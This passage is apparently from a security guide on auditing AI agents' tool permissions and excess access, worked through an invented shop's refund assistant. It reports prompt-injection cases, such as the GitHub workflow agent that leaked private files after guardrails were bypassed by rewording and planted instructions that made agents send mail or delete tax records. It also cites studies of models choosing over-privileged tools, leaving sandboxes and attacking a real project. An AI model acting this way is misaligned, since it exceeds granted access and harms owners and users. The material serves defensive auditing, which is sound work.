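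The register also needs a list of intended flows, each with a source and a destination, because pairs of operations and resources can't express this leak. Reading orders and sending email are both intended, but sending orders to a stranger's address is not. The shop has two sources (tickets and orders) and two kinds of destination (the address of the customer the data concerns, and any other address), which makes four possible flows. The owner intended only the two that send customers their own data, so the other two are excess.

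Limiting `find_order` to orders placed by the ticket's author is better than restricting `send_email` to customers' addresses, because under the email restriction a customer could still write a ticket that gets the agent to include somebody else's order in the reply. The assistant should also start a new session for each ticket, since otherwise the previous customer's order may still be in the model's context.

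The auditor can confirm the path on a copy of the system by planting a marker in a fake order, retrieving the order with `find_order`, and sending the result to a test mailbox with `send_email`.

### The GitHub Agentic Workflows demonstration

GitHub Agentic Workflows lets a team describe a task in ordinary language and have an AI agent carry it out automatically in response to events in a code repository. In July 2026, the security vendor Noma showed that such an agent could publish private files. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that started whenever someone was assigned an issue, which is a request or bug report that anyone can file in a public repository. The agent read the issue's title and text, could post a comment in reply, and could read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

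In a test on an account belonging to Noma's lab, Levi filed an issue that looked like a routine request from a sales executive. After an automation assigned it, the agent fetched a file from a public repository and another from a private one, then posted the contents of both in a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but Levi got past them by rewording the request.

In March, GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) had already warned of this kind of leak, saying that a prompt-injected agent could hide secrets in issues and comments. GitHub runs the agent in a container behind a firewall, but the firewall couldn't prevent this leak because the workflow was supposed to post comments.

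Levi calls the problem a vulnerability in GitHub's product, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes it to the workflow's configuration. As in the 2025 attack through GitHub repositories, whether the agent's access was excessive depends on its job. If the team wanted the agent to consult private code before answering, every permission was intended, and an audit could have found the problem only by tracing the path from a private repository to a public comment.

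GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes two settings that can block such a path. One limits which repositories the agent can access. The other hides content written by people below a chosen trust level, so the agent probably would not have seen an outsider's issue. A workflow meant to answer outsiders can't hide their content, so limiting the repositories is usually the better fix.

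### Noma's counts of risky capabilities

Noma has also counted how often the capabilities that enable such leaks occur together. It labelled hundreds of popular MCP servers with eight risky capabilities, and did the same for skills, which are written instructions that an agent loads into its context. According to Help Net Security, half of the servers that could communicate externally also took in untrusted input and had access to sensitive data. Many a single server therefore apparently has all the capabilities needed for a leak, whereas *GitLost* needed one agent with several permissions.

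Security Boulevard's *The Half of Agent Security You’re Not Governing* (2026) gives more of Noma's figures. In organisations, 76% of MCP servers had high-risk capabilities, and one in four popular servers could run arbitrary code. The most common capability was changing data, found in 60% of servers and 57% of skills. These figures don't establish Security Boulevard's conclusion that most deployed agents could cause irreversible damage, because they describe servers and skills, not agents, and many changes to data are easy to reverse.

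Noma sells protection for agents and chose the labels itself. Its counts, like the surveys of live servers, don't account for what owners intended.

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) labelled 12,230 tools and found only two that could take in outside content, read private data and send data over the network. An auditor who examined those tools one at a time would therefore almost never see all three abilities together.

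### Searching a large set of tools

Testing all combinations of tools may be impractical because their number grows so fast. An agent with 30 tools has more than a billion possible subsets, and a sequence of calls can use the same tool more than once.

To keep the search manageable, the auditor gives each tool coarse labels for whether it takes in text that outsiders can write, reads private data, or sends data out. For 30 tools, that takes 90 yes-or-no decisions. If 6 tools take in outside text, 5 read private data and 4 send data out, there are 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 combinations with one tool of each kind. Many will have the same source and destination, so the auditor can group those and test one combination from each group.

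Labels can still miss several things:

- Some harm doesn't involve data leaving. Replit's agent deleted a production database with no attacker present. Security Boulevard also describes a malicious prompt in Amazon's Q coding extension that directed the agent to wipe the user's disk and delete cloud resources. The auditor should add a label for changing or deleting data, and treat a tool with that label as dangerous even without the other three.
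- Outsiders may be able to write to a source that looks internal. Help Net Security describes an attack in which the malicious text arrived in a company's customer database through a public web form.
- A way out may not look like one. A tool that posts comments or displays images from the web can send data to a stranger.
- Labels don't show how much a tool can reach. `find_order` gets the same label whether it returns one customer's orders or everybody's.
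- Two tools may do more together than their labels suggest, as when one of the Git server's tools displayed a file that another had staged from outside the repository.

The labels may also be wrong. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, a language model assigned the labels with 85.5% precision and 98.0% recall. The false alarms take up some of the auditor's time, but the 2% of risky tools that the model missed would be more serious, because missing a tool also means missing every path through it. Microsoft (2026) recommends a more cautious rule for AI workflows on GitHub, which treats a workflow as high-risk if it processes untrusted content and has at least one of secrets, file-reading tools or an external channel.

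### Permissions spread over several agents

The parts of a dangerous path may also belong to different agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to find such paths from a company's list of permissions. The method draws an arrow from agent U to agent V if their permissions cover distant enough parts of the company and either U can write to something V reads or the two can exchange messages. Messages count in both directions, because a sub-agent's reply can influence the agent that gave it the task.

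If A(V) is the set of actions that agent V may perform, the effective autonomy of U is

E(U) = ⋃ A(V), taken over U itself and every agent V that the arrows lead to from U.

Parisel measures the distance between two actions by where their resources sit in the company's hierarchy:

d = F · 2^−(2D+1).

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the whole company at depth 0. F is a number from 1 to 2 that rises with sensitivity.

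In Parisel's worked example, one agent can write to wire transfers and an approval queue. Both are in Finance, at depth 2, and F is 1.75, so the distance is 1.75/32, or about 0.055. A second agent reads the queue and also a software release manifest in Engineering. The smallest unit containing both departments is at depth 1, so the distance from wire transfers to the manifest is 1.75/8, or about 0.219, which is exactly the threshold Parisel chose for drawing an arrow. The first agent's effective autonomy now spans four times the distance, although nobody has changed its permissions.

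An entry in the queue can also authorise access to the manifest, so one agent can approve what the other reads. The method therefore flags the pair, which separate checks would miss because each agent is well under the example's individual limit of 0.5.

The calculation is fast because it compares pairs of actions instead of subsets of agents. For 20 agents with 50 actions each, it needs at most 20 × 19 × 50² = 950,000 comparisons. But Parisel hasn't tested the method on a real company. The method will probably raise many false alarms, since it assumes that an agent gains the permissions of every agent it can influence. It can also miss dangerous pairs within a department. If the shop had one agent that requested refunds and another that approved them, the two might be too close in the hierarchy to get an arrow. The owner could lower the threshold, but that would cause more false alarms.

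### How access grows after approval

Parisel's model also leaves out time, so it can't show whether an agent still has access it no longer needs. Suppose the shop ran a pilot in which the refund assistant could pay refunds as well as look them up. When the pilot ended, the owner removed the payment tool, but nobody revoked its token. Any program that can read the server's configuration can still use that token to pay out money.

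A user's approval can also outlast its purpose. Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* reports a test by the security vendor OX Security in which a user gave a server permanent approval to open a harmless file. The server later opened a file containing secrets without asking the user again. Anthropic replied that this was the documented behaviour of an "always-allow" permission in Claude Code.

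Delegation can also spread access. If an agent passes its own token to a sub-agent for one small step, the sub-agent can do everything the token allows until the token expires or somebody revokes it.

Server updates are harder to notice because the company may not have made them. Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, points out that an owner who connects a server implicitly accepts every tool it offers, including tools it adds later. He proposes a fixed list of permitted tools for each server. For example, an agent connected to Gmail could search messages and write drafts, but the host would refuse any tool that deleted mail, no matter when the server added it. Metere's company distributes software that does this, but the idea doesn't depend on its product.

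A list of tool names won't reveal that a tool has changed if its name stays the same. *SchemaCaps* (2026) describes a test server that changed its `read_file` tool mid-session. The new version kept the same name and description but dropped a sandbox restriction and accepted a web address as an extra argument. Clients built on MCP's Python and TypeScript SDKs sent calls that only the new version allowed. The SDKs passed on the server's notice of the change only if the developer had written code to receive it. Claude Code's documentation describes permission rules that match tool names, so an earlier approval would presumably also cover the new version.

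The simplest protection is to pin each tool's definition, so that any change requires a new approval. *SchemaCaps* describes this as sound, but in its data pinning required 2,911 approvals, 907 of them for added tools. People who see that many requests will probably stop reading them. A company with a few servers would get far fewer requests, so pinning is a sensible default there.

A tool's behaviour can change even when its definition is pinned. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated the same calls to 16 servers over several weeks and found that seven tools' answers had changed, although every recorded server version was the same. An unchanged version number therefore doesn't guarantee the same results. The changes aren't evidence of wider access, since some answers, such as weather forecasts, are supposed to change. In the same study, renaming a folder on the test machine was enough to change the list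 of directories that a file server reported it could access.

### CreepScope's measure of unneeded authority

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, measure how much access an agent has at each step of a task. They separate the permissions the current step requires, those the rest of the task will require, and those the agent has been granted, can reach and has exercised. If A_t is the set of permissions reachable at step t and P_t the set required at that step, the total exposure over a task of T steps is

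Exposure = Σ |A_t \ P_t|, for t = 1 to T,

that is, the number of unneeded permissions at each step, added up over the task. This measure is stricter than excess access, because it counts a permission that the owner intended the agent to have whenever the current step doesn't need it.

In the simplest example, an agent reads a file, changes a configuration and sends a message. Each step needs one permission, shown in the table as R, C or M.

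| Step | Needed | All granted at the start | Added when needed and kept | Expires after each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | R | R, C, M: 2 unneeded | R: 0 | R: 0 |
| Configure | C | R, C, M: 2 unneeded | R, C: 1 unneeded | C: 0 |
| Message | M | R, C, M: 2 unneeded | R, C, M: 2 unneeded | M: 0 |
| Total exposure | | 6 | 3 | 0 |

Half of the 6 comes from granting permissions too early, and the other half from keeping them after their last use. Adding permissions only when needed removes the first half, but removing the second requires expiry or revocation.

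Yu and colleagues then simulated 12 workflows for storage, communication and cloud operations. Average exposure was 117.33 when the agent had every permission in the simulated domain, 26 when it started with only the permissions its task needed, 13 when it gained those permissions as needed and kept them, and 0 when each permission expired after its step. Permissions kept after their last use accounted for 13 of the average exposure in each of the first three cases.

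These figures illustrate the measure but aren't evidence about real agents. The zero arises because the simulation knew exactly which permission each step required and granted nothing else. Yu and colleagues call this an upper bound on what expiry can achieve. The 26 and 13 also follow from the design. Every step needs one new permission, so a task of T steps must score T(T − 1) if the agent starts with all the permissions it needs and half that if it gains them one by one. The 117.33 depends on how many unneeded permissions the researchers put in each domain.

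They also ran a live test using one small model, Qwen2 7B, on one simulated email task with three random seeds. After the agent had sent an approved message, it received a fake delivery receipt containing an instruction to send another message to an outsider. The model tried to do so every time. The second message went out in all nine runs where the agent still had permission to send, and in none of the three where that permission had expired. The agent completed the legitimate task in every run. The three seeds produced the same sequence of actions, so the result is closer to one observation than to three. The test confirms that an expired permission stops a call that the model attempts, but a real system would also have to determine what each step needs and handle retries.

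An auditor can still use this method. After a task ends, the auditor tries to reach a planted marker with each of the task's credentials, including any that sub-agents received. If a token still works, access has continued past the end of the task, regardless of the token's stated expiry date.

### When to audit again

The owner needs to know which events make an audit result out of date.

| Event | What to check again |
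|---|---|
| A new server or tool appears | The tool itself, then every path through it |
| A tool's description, schema or annotations change | What the tool can reach, including through arguments that the old schema rejected |
| The server's code, host machine or launch settings change | Access to files, databases and the network |
| A role, token or scope changes, or a provider redefines one | The operations that the credential allows |
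| Outsiders can write to a new source, or a tool can send to a new destination | The flows between them |
| Agents start to share storage, exchange messages or delegate work | The combined permissions of those agents |
| A pilot ends, or an owner leaves | Whether old tokens and approvals still work |
| Six months pass without an audit | Everything in the register |

These triggers work only if somebody notices the event, but coding agents sometimes install servers themselves. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) reports sessions in which agents picked abandoned packages, usually because the model had learned the name from its training data. The servers didn't appear in any list of installed software, so the auditor has to look for them on developers' machines.

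Tools also change often. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that, by the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the tools it followed and deprecated another 22.1%. A public registry may not reveal such changes. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) reports that the registry it studied doesn't keep versions of tool definitions. The company should therefore save each server's `tools/list` response at the time of the audit and compare it with a new one every day, which a short script can do.

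The comparison can't detect new code behind an unchanged definition, especially on a remote server that somebody else runs. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* recommends tying each approval to the exact content the owner approved and repeating the checks on a schedule. Watching for changes also can't replace the first audit. OX Security found that 82% of the malicious MCP servers it tracked were already malicious in the first version it saw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*.

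A new audit does not have to repeat all the earlier work. If the agent with 30 tools gains one that sends data out, that tool adds 6 × 5 = 30 combinations, and the auditor does not need to recheck the original 120 unless something else has changed.

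## Whether excess access matters if it is never used

The shop's refund assistant has read two tables and has never used any of its 50 pairs of excess access. Its owner may reasonably wonder why anyone should spend time cutting down the role. The case for doing so has three premises:

1. A call to the tool can use the access.
2. An error, a prompt injection or the model's own choice of tool may lead to that call.
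3. The remaining safeguards don't reliably stop it.

If all three premises hold, the owner should remove the access or record a reason for keeping it. The first is true by definition, because excess access is reachable access. The other two depend on how agents and safeguards behave, so evidence could count against them.

A clean log is only weak evidence against the second premise. If an assistant has handled n independent conversations without using its excess access, the true rate of use could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 3,000 conversations, that upper limit is one in 1,000, and at that rate the next 3,000 would include about three uses on average. The calculation also assumes that future conversations will resemble past ones, which may stop being true if the owner installs a different model or an attacker targets the shop.

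### Agents that choose more power than they need

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu et al., 2026) tests whether agents use more privilege than they need when nobody is attacking them. Its benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 scenarios with simulated tools. In each scenario, the agent gets a task and six tools that can each complete it. Three are standard tools, and the other three are more powerful, for example because they skip validation or use an administrator's rights. The first call to each standard tool returns a temporary error unrelated to permissions. The agent has five turns, and its choice counts as over-privileged if it uses a powerful tool before trying every standard one.

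Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The small open-weight model Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9%, while GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10%. Errors made the behaviour more common. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one standard tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably reduce over-privileged choices, probably because the requests that lead to them contain nothing harmful. One such method cut Qwen2.5-7B's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

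Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the benchmark on eight models in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* and showed that its measure leaves out many uses of powerful tools. The measure doesn't count a powerful tool that the agent calls after all three standard tools have failed once, even though retrying a standard tool would have worked. Kimi K2.5 made an over-privileged choice in 18.0% of scenarios by the original measure, but used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3%. Some of those calls are defensible, since the agent couldn't know that a retry would succeed. But the error messages described the faults as temporary, and a careful employee would probably have tried again before using master credentials. When every tool worked the first time, the two Qwen models tested used a powerful one in only 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios.

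The agents had permission to use all six tools, so none of these choices broke a rule. The benchmark therefore measures how readily agents use access they don't need, which is the subject of the second premise. They may do so more or less often with real tools.

*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports even higher rates, which need more caution. It tested ten models on requests about email, online shopping and files. In the first task, the model picked one of 20 skills for each of 600 requests. In the second, it received a skill's full instructions and chose tools for 1,543 requests. Models failed 35.5% to 52.7% of the time in the first task and 45.2% to 66.6% in the second. Failure rates in the first task varied widely with the wording of the request, from 3.3% to 16.7% when it made the necessary authority fairly clear to 75.3% to 87.3% when it hinted at a broader scope than the job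 needed.

The results for the second task probably overstate the problem, because any tool outside the reference set counts as over-privileged, even a harmless extra read, and an empty answer counts as a failure. This affects one of the main conclusions of Li and colleagues, that larger GPT models are less safe. GPT-5.4 failed more often than GPT-5.4-mini, but it gave no usable answer to 22.8% of requests, and it chose tools outside the reference set less often than the smaller model (43.8% against 58.8%).

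The models in FORTIS also only named tools without running them, and they were not told to prefer the least powerful option. The models in Xu's test were told to prefer it, and they almost always picked a minimal grant from a list. Models can evidently recognise a smaller grant, but users rarely ask them to look for one.

### Prompt injection and sandbox escapes

GrantBox, the sandbox in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, tests whether an attacker can misuse an agent's access. It connects agents to ten real MCP servers with 122 tools for cloud systems, databases and personal data. The researchers combined 100 ordinary requests with 50 malicious ones to make 500 attack cases per mode for each of four models. Attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time when the agent chose each step as it went and 79.05% when it planned the whole task first, an average of 84.80%.

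The models were GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-v3, all now old, and the researchers added no defences, so the 84.80% is a poor estimate for a current, defended agent. It does show how much an attacker could do with an agent's existing permissions if the other protections failed.

Anthropic has more recently tested whether its models use access that a task's designer meant to withhold. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports the results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox.

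| Model | Scenarios in which it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

These rates are probably not typical of everyday use, because most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping, and a model that respected the boundary had to leave the task unfinished. But agents face similar choices at work, as when PocketOS's coding agent hit a credential problem and used a token it found in another file. Even at 3.1%, Mythos 5.2 crossed the boundary in more than 50 scenarios. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the widely available Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

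The 3.1% may also understate the rate outside tests. Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

### Whether anyone confirms a destructive call

Some owners rely on a person to stop a harmful call. The host can show its own approval prompt, or an MCP server can send a question for the host to show the user, which the protocol calls elicitation. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined the source code of both servers and hosts. From a sample of 1,000 repositories in the official MCP registry, they estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation on the server (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%). Of 41 open-source hosts and agent development kits, 32 had no approval step by default, including 16 of the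 25 finished applications.

Yao and colleagues then paired each destructive tool in their sample with each application. In 60.7% of pairs, the call would run by default without enforced human approval. Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, reduced the share to 47.5%.

Server and client developers often rely on each other to confirm destructive calls. The developer of one mapping server turned off its confirmations by default because clients supposedly check destructive calls themselves. Even among the 168 tools that request confirmation by default, 130 could still run if the host couldn't show the request to the user.

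In a live test, a user asked an agent to delete an old draft from a list of notes. The list also contained a planted instruction to delete some tax records. Four of the five low-cost models tested deleted the records in 479 of their 960 runs, while the fifth never tried. Some versions of the server required an extra argument, `confirm=true`, before deleting anything. The planted text didn't mention this argument, but the models often supplied it themselves, and 127 of 169 attempted deletions succeeded. Requiring confirmation is therefore not an independent safeguard when the model can provide it.

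These results give every application equal weight, however many people use it. They also describe default settings, and a company can turn approvals on. If every application prompted for all tools except those annotated as safe, the share of unapproved pairs would fall to 5.4%. But users would see many more pointless prompts. Among tools that the researchers' software flagged as destructive but that turned out not to be, the share of pairs that trigger a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

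People may stop reading permission prompts that are nearly always harmless. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) supports this concern with a vendor's figure that users approved 93% of a coding agent's permission prompts. The paper's text doesn't name the vendor, but its reference is to a post by John Hughes on Anthropic's engineering blog, dated 25 March 2026, about an automatic mode for Claude Code.

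The 93% approval rate shows that most prompts interrupted the user without stopping anything. It doesn't show that users approved carelessly, because careful users would have approved the same share if 93% of the requests were appropriate. To find out how well approval works, a researcher would have to mix harmful requests with ordinary ones and count how many of the harmful ones users refuse.

Instructions to the model help too, but not enough to replace enforcement. Parkinson and colleagues labelled each tool with its level of power and told the models to prefer the least powerful one. Qwen3.5-397B then made over-privileged choices in 2.9% of scenarios, down from 38.4%, but it still used a powerful tool at some point in 39.3% of scenarios, down from 77.2%.

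### The case for leaving access in place

Owners often grant broad access because it makes an agent useful. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa describe a coding assistant with a GitHub token that lets it use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. To summarise one project's open issues, it needs only two read tools and access to one repository. But the next task may be to fix a failing build, which requires write access, and the one after that may involve another repository. With a token limited to the first task, the assistant would have to fail or ask for more access each time. Frequent requests may also make people approve them less carefully, so narrower access could weaken a safeguard it was meant to support.

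An agent that avoids unnecessarily powerful tools can also complete few tasks. In the ToolPrivBench rerun, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a powerful tool in only 7.9% of scenarios, but it completed just 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. Kimi K2.5 completed 92.8%, mostly by using powerful tools, and a manager who needs the work done might well prefer it.

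Excess access is also so common that finding it reveals little about which systems are in danger. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite one vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows were over-privileged. Most of that access presumably never causes harm, and the time an engineer spends removing it could go to fixing a flaw that attackers are already using.

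Finally, newer models seem to misuse access less. The misuse rate in Anthropic's sandbox tests fell by more than 90% from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) reports a similar contrast. During a UK government test in July 2026, Mythos 5 was supposed to attack a simulated network but went on to target a real software project. When Anthropic replayed the test from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

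These are good reasons not to treat every finding as urgent, but they don't justify most of the shop's excess access. The argument from usefulness supports only access that helps with the job, and the owner can add that to the register as intended access. Nobody needs the payroll table or the deletion function to look up a refund, so removing access to them wouldn't make any lookup fail. Models have improved, which weakens the second premise, but an owner may later switch to a cheaper model, and four of the five low-cost models in the notes test followed the planted instruction.

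The case for broad access is much stronger for a general-purpose assistant whose tasks change every day. For such agents, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose a small permanent grant and temporary extensions within limits set by the owner. Each extension uses up a budget at a rate of

cost per minute = s × Σ (h × w), where s = 1/(1 − φ).

Here w is the power of each extra permission, such as 1 for reading and 3 for writing, and h starts at 1 and rises with repeated requests. φ is the fraction of three properties that the session has acquired: it has taken in untrusted text, it has had access to sensitive data, and it can change or send something outside. The system refuses any request that would give the session all three, whatever the budget.

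Suppose an assistant has read public issues, which are untrusted text, and now wants to read a public project's code. Then φ is 1/3, s is 1.5 and the cost is 1.5 units a minute. Adding write access raises φ to 2/3, s to 3 and the total power to 4, so the cost becomes 12 units a minute. In the paper's example, the assistant reads for six minutes, then adds write access for another six. The rate for the second six minutes is 14 rather than 12 because the assistant has made a second request. The total is 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units, compared with 240 for taking both permissions for 20 minutes at the start.

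The numbers are illustrative, and it is unclear whether the system would work in practice. The researchers also argue that narrow grants cause failures and prompt fatigue, but they do not measure how often. The AuthBench results, in which models left out permissions their tasks needed, at least support the concern about failures. The researchers acknowledge that time limits have a weakness too, because an agent can disclose a secret within seconds of getting access. They would therefore forbid irreversible actions or require approval for each one.

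### Rating a finding

An owner with 50 excess pairs needs to know which to deal with first. An auditor can rate each finding by how bad the resulting call would be and how likely it is to happen, using four criteria:

- **Consequence:** whether the worst result of using the access would be minor or serious.
- **Reversibility:** whether the owner could undo the damage in an acceptable time. A backup may restore a deleted table, but nobody can undo a disclosure.
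- **Exposure to untrusted input:** whether text that outsiders can write reaches the model in the same session.
- **Remaining safeguards:** whether a control outside the model would have to fail before the access could be used.

If a control blocks the call completely, the rating applies only to the credential's excess access. Human approval should count as a safeguard only if the application prompts for this tool, shows what the call will do, and prompts rarely enough for people to read each request. Instructions to the model and tool annotations don't count as safeguards.

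The table combines the criteria. An integration has one protection if no text from outsiders reaches the model, and a second if a control outside the model passed the auditor's tests.

| Worst result | Both protections | One protection | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Low | Low | Low |
| Serious but reversible | Low | Medium | High |
| Serious and irreversible | Medium | High | Critical |

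A serious and irreversible result rates medium even with both protections, because controls can fail and agents can cause damage without an attacker, as Replit's did. The table gives these ratings for the shop.

| Finding | Worst result | Protections | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the shipping zones | Minor, since the shop publishes them | Neither | Low |
| Update orders | Serious, but the shop has successfully restored this table from a backup | Neither | High |
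| Delete payment records | Serious, and irreversible as far as anyone knows, because the shop has never tested a restore | Neither | Critical |
| Read payroll through the free SQL tool | Serious and irreversible | Neither | Critical |
| Read payroll with the role's password, if the tool allows only three fixed queries | Serious and irreversible | One: the server's code | High |

The auditor can establish exposure and safeguards mostly by tracing where text comes from and trying the call. Reversibility depends partly on judgement. A trial restore shows whether the payments would come back, but the owner has to decide how many hours the shop could go without them.

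Assessing consequence takes the most judgement, and even careful raters disagree about it. In the study of destructive tools, two language models read the same code and agreed on the type of confirmation for 95% of tools, but on whether a tool was destructive for only 89%. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.93 and 0.70, where 1 is perfect. When people checked a sample, they disagreed with the models about destructiveness only where the models had called an action destructive and the people considered it reversible or harmless. An independent rater who checked Parkinson and colleagues' labels for 150 tools chose the same class (read, write or administer) for 82%. Of the 27 disagreements, 20 were about whether a tool merely wrote data or administered the system.

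Two people should therefore rate the consequences separately and discuss any differences, and the owner should make the final decision. The boundaries in the rating table are also judgements that nobody has checked against real incidents. A clinic, for example, might reasonably treat every disclosure of patient data as critical. The audit report should show all four criteria beside the overall rating, because a single scale can give the same score to very different grants, as Microsoft's does.

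## The audit within an AI vulnerability assessment programme

The shop's owner now has a rated list of findings, but excess access is only one possible problem with the refund assistant. An AI vulnerability assessment is a planned search for security weaknesses in a system built around a model, and it usually covers five areas.

| Area | What the assessors want to know | A possible finding in the shop |
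|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour | How easily can a user or planted text steer the model? | A customer's message gets the assistant to query payroll |
| Application | Does the surrounding software check identities, inputs and outputs? | The website shows one customer another's conversation |
| Infrastructure | Are the machines, networks and administration pages secure? | A debugging page is open to the internet |
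| Supply chain | Can the company trust the models, packages and servers it gets from others? | An update to the database server contains malicious code |
| Integrations | What can each tool do in its backend, and was it meant to? | The refund tool can delete payment records |

The scope audit covers the last row, which assessors who look only for defects can easily miss. The security company AppSec Labs publishes a catalogue with five tests for tools, most of which are meant to detect missing checks, such as a tool that runs a privileged function for an ordinary user. In one test, the assessor instead lists everything the model can do and compares the list with what the product needs. AppSec Labs does this test by hand and calls it "a design judgement made against intent".

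Adversarial testing of the model estimates how easily someone can steer the agent, while the scope audit bounds what a steered agent could do. Suppose testers send the refund assistant 500 messages with planted instructions, and 10 of them lead to a forbidden query. The 2% rate applies to one model, one system prompt and one set of attacks. OWASP AI Exchange adds that resistance to single messages doesn't predict resistance over a long conversation. The 50 excess pairs, by contrast, stay the same if the shop changes models. Once the shop removes them, the same 10 messages can at worst expose rows from the three tables the tool needs.

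### Which to do first

The audit should normally come before the adversarial testing because it gives the testers better targets. The OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to tailor their attacks to the system's sensitive data and the actions it can trigger. Testers who know that the refund tool can delete payment records will try to make it delete them. Without that knowledge, they may spend their time on less serious problems, such as getting the assistant to write something rude.

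Cutting permissions after adversarial testing also makes some of the test results obsolete. The OWASP AI Exchange tells testers to use the same tools, permissions and configuration as in production. If the shop tests the assistant in May and replaces its database role in June, some of the harm demonstrated in May will no longer be possible.

SRLabs' *AI Security*, a security company's description of its services, puts the model last for a similar reason. Its testers begin with exposed systems and configuration, then examine identities and privileges, then the application around the model. In one published case, a public assistant had a debugging mode turned on, which led the testers to administrative credentials and then to the assistant's identity tokens, so they never had to test the model. SRLabs sells this kind of testing, but it makes clear that one case can't show how common the problem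 is.

The order should be reversed in some situations:

- The assistant has no tools, or can only read public information. Most of the possible harm is then in what it writes.
- The owner has knowingly approved broad access, as for a coding agent that works on every repository. An audit may find little excess, so the remaining risk depends mainly on how easily someone can steer the agent.
- The company has changed the model behind integrations that it audited recently. The tools' reach is probably the same, but the model's resistance may not be.
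- Someone may already be steering the agent. The company should suspend the agent's credentials, find out how the attack works, and leave the full audit until afterwards.

### The audit cycle

Each stage of the audit produces something that the next stage needs, and somebody has to be responsible for it.

| Stage | Input | Output | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Host configurations, tool lists, stored credentials | A list of integrations, each with a named owner | Security team |
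| Register | The inventory and the evidence of what each owner wanted | A signed entry of intended access | Tool's owner, from the auditor's draft |
| Measurement | A copy of the deployment and written authorisation | Reachable access, with untested parts marked | Auditor |
| Comparison | The register and the measurements | Excess pairs and unintended flows | Auditor |
| Rating | The excess access | Findings in order of urgency | Two raters, then the tool's owner |
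| Correction | The rated findings | Narrower roles, tokens or code, or a signed reason for leaving access in place | Backend's administrator and tool's developer |
| Retest | The corrected deployment and the original tests | A closed or reopened finding | Auditor |

An omission from the inventory affects every later stage. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has a catalogue of AI controls. The accompanying *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) tell auditors to check a list of tools and plug-ins against independent records, including interface documentation, partnership agreements and data-flow diagrams. In the shop, a payment provider's invoice might reveal an unlisted integration.

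Whoever fixes a finding should not also close it. OWASP's *MCP02:2025*, the entry on growing permissions in its list of MCP risks, similarly recommends that whoever can grant permissions should not also be able to deploy code or change production settings. Separating these roles may be impractical in a company with three engineers, but one of them can still repeat another's tests.

Corrections can be undone after the retest. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management*, part of a set of practices for building agents, describes how this happens. An agent gets an access-denied error, and somebody widens its permissions without asking whether the agent was supposed to make that request. Each change is small, so no single review reveals the growth. In the shop, an engineer who sees the refund tool fail on the customers table should check the register first. The owner ruled that table out,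 so the error means the restriction is working.

Companies can also begin the cycle before a tool goes live. AWS's *AGENTSEC09-BP01 Integrate AI-powered vulnerability scanning across the development lifecycle* recommends reviewing designs before anyone writes code and checking each code change for permissions that are too broad. Narrowing a role is easiest before launch because no other program depends on it yet.

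### A complete finding

The invented shop's report on its refund tool might look like this. The auditor worked on a copy of production with invented data.

| Field | Record |
|---|---|
| Finding | The refund lookup tool can delete payment records, change 12 tables and read payroll |
| Intended access | Read orders, payments and refund rules, with orders and payments limited to the customer in the conversation; the head of customer support signed this entry before testing |
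| Reachable access | 53 pairs: 40 reads, 12 updates and one deletion |
| Excess access | 50 pairs, plus the orders and payments of every other customer |
| Evidence | The role's permissions account for 52 pairs and a stored function for the deletion. Calls through the tool confirmed 40 of the 50 excess pairs. The tool also returned a planted employee's name from payroll and a second test customer's order |
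| Not tested | 10 of the 12 updates, which the role permits and the server's code doesn't block |
| Consequence | Serious: lost payment records and disclosed salaries |
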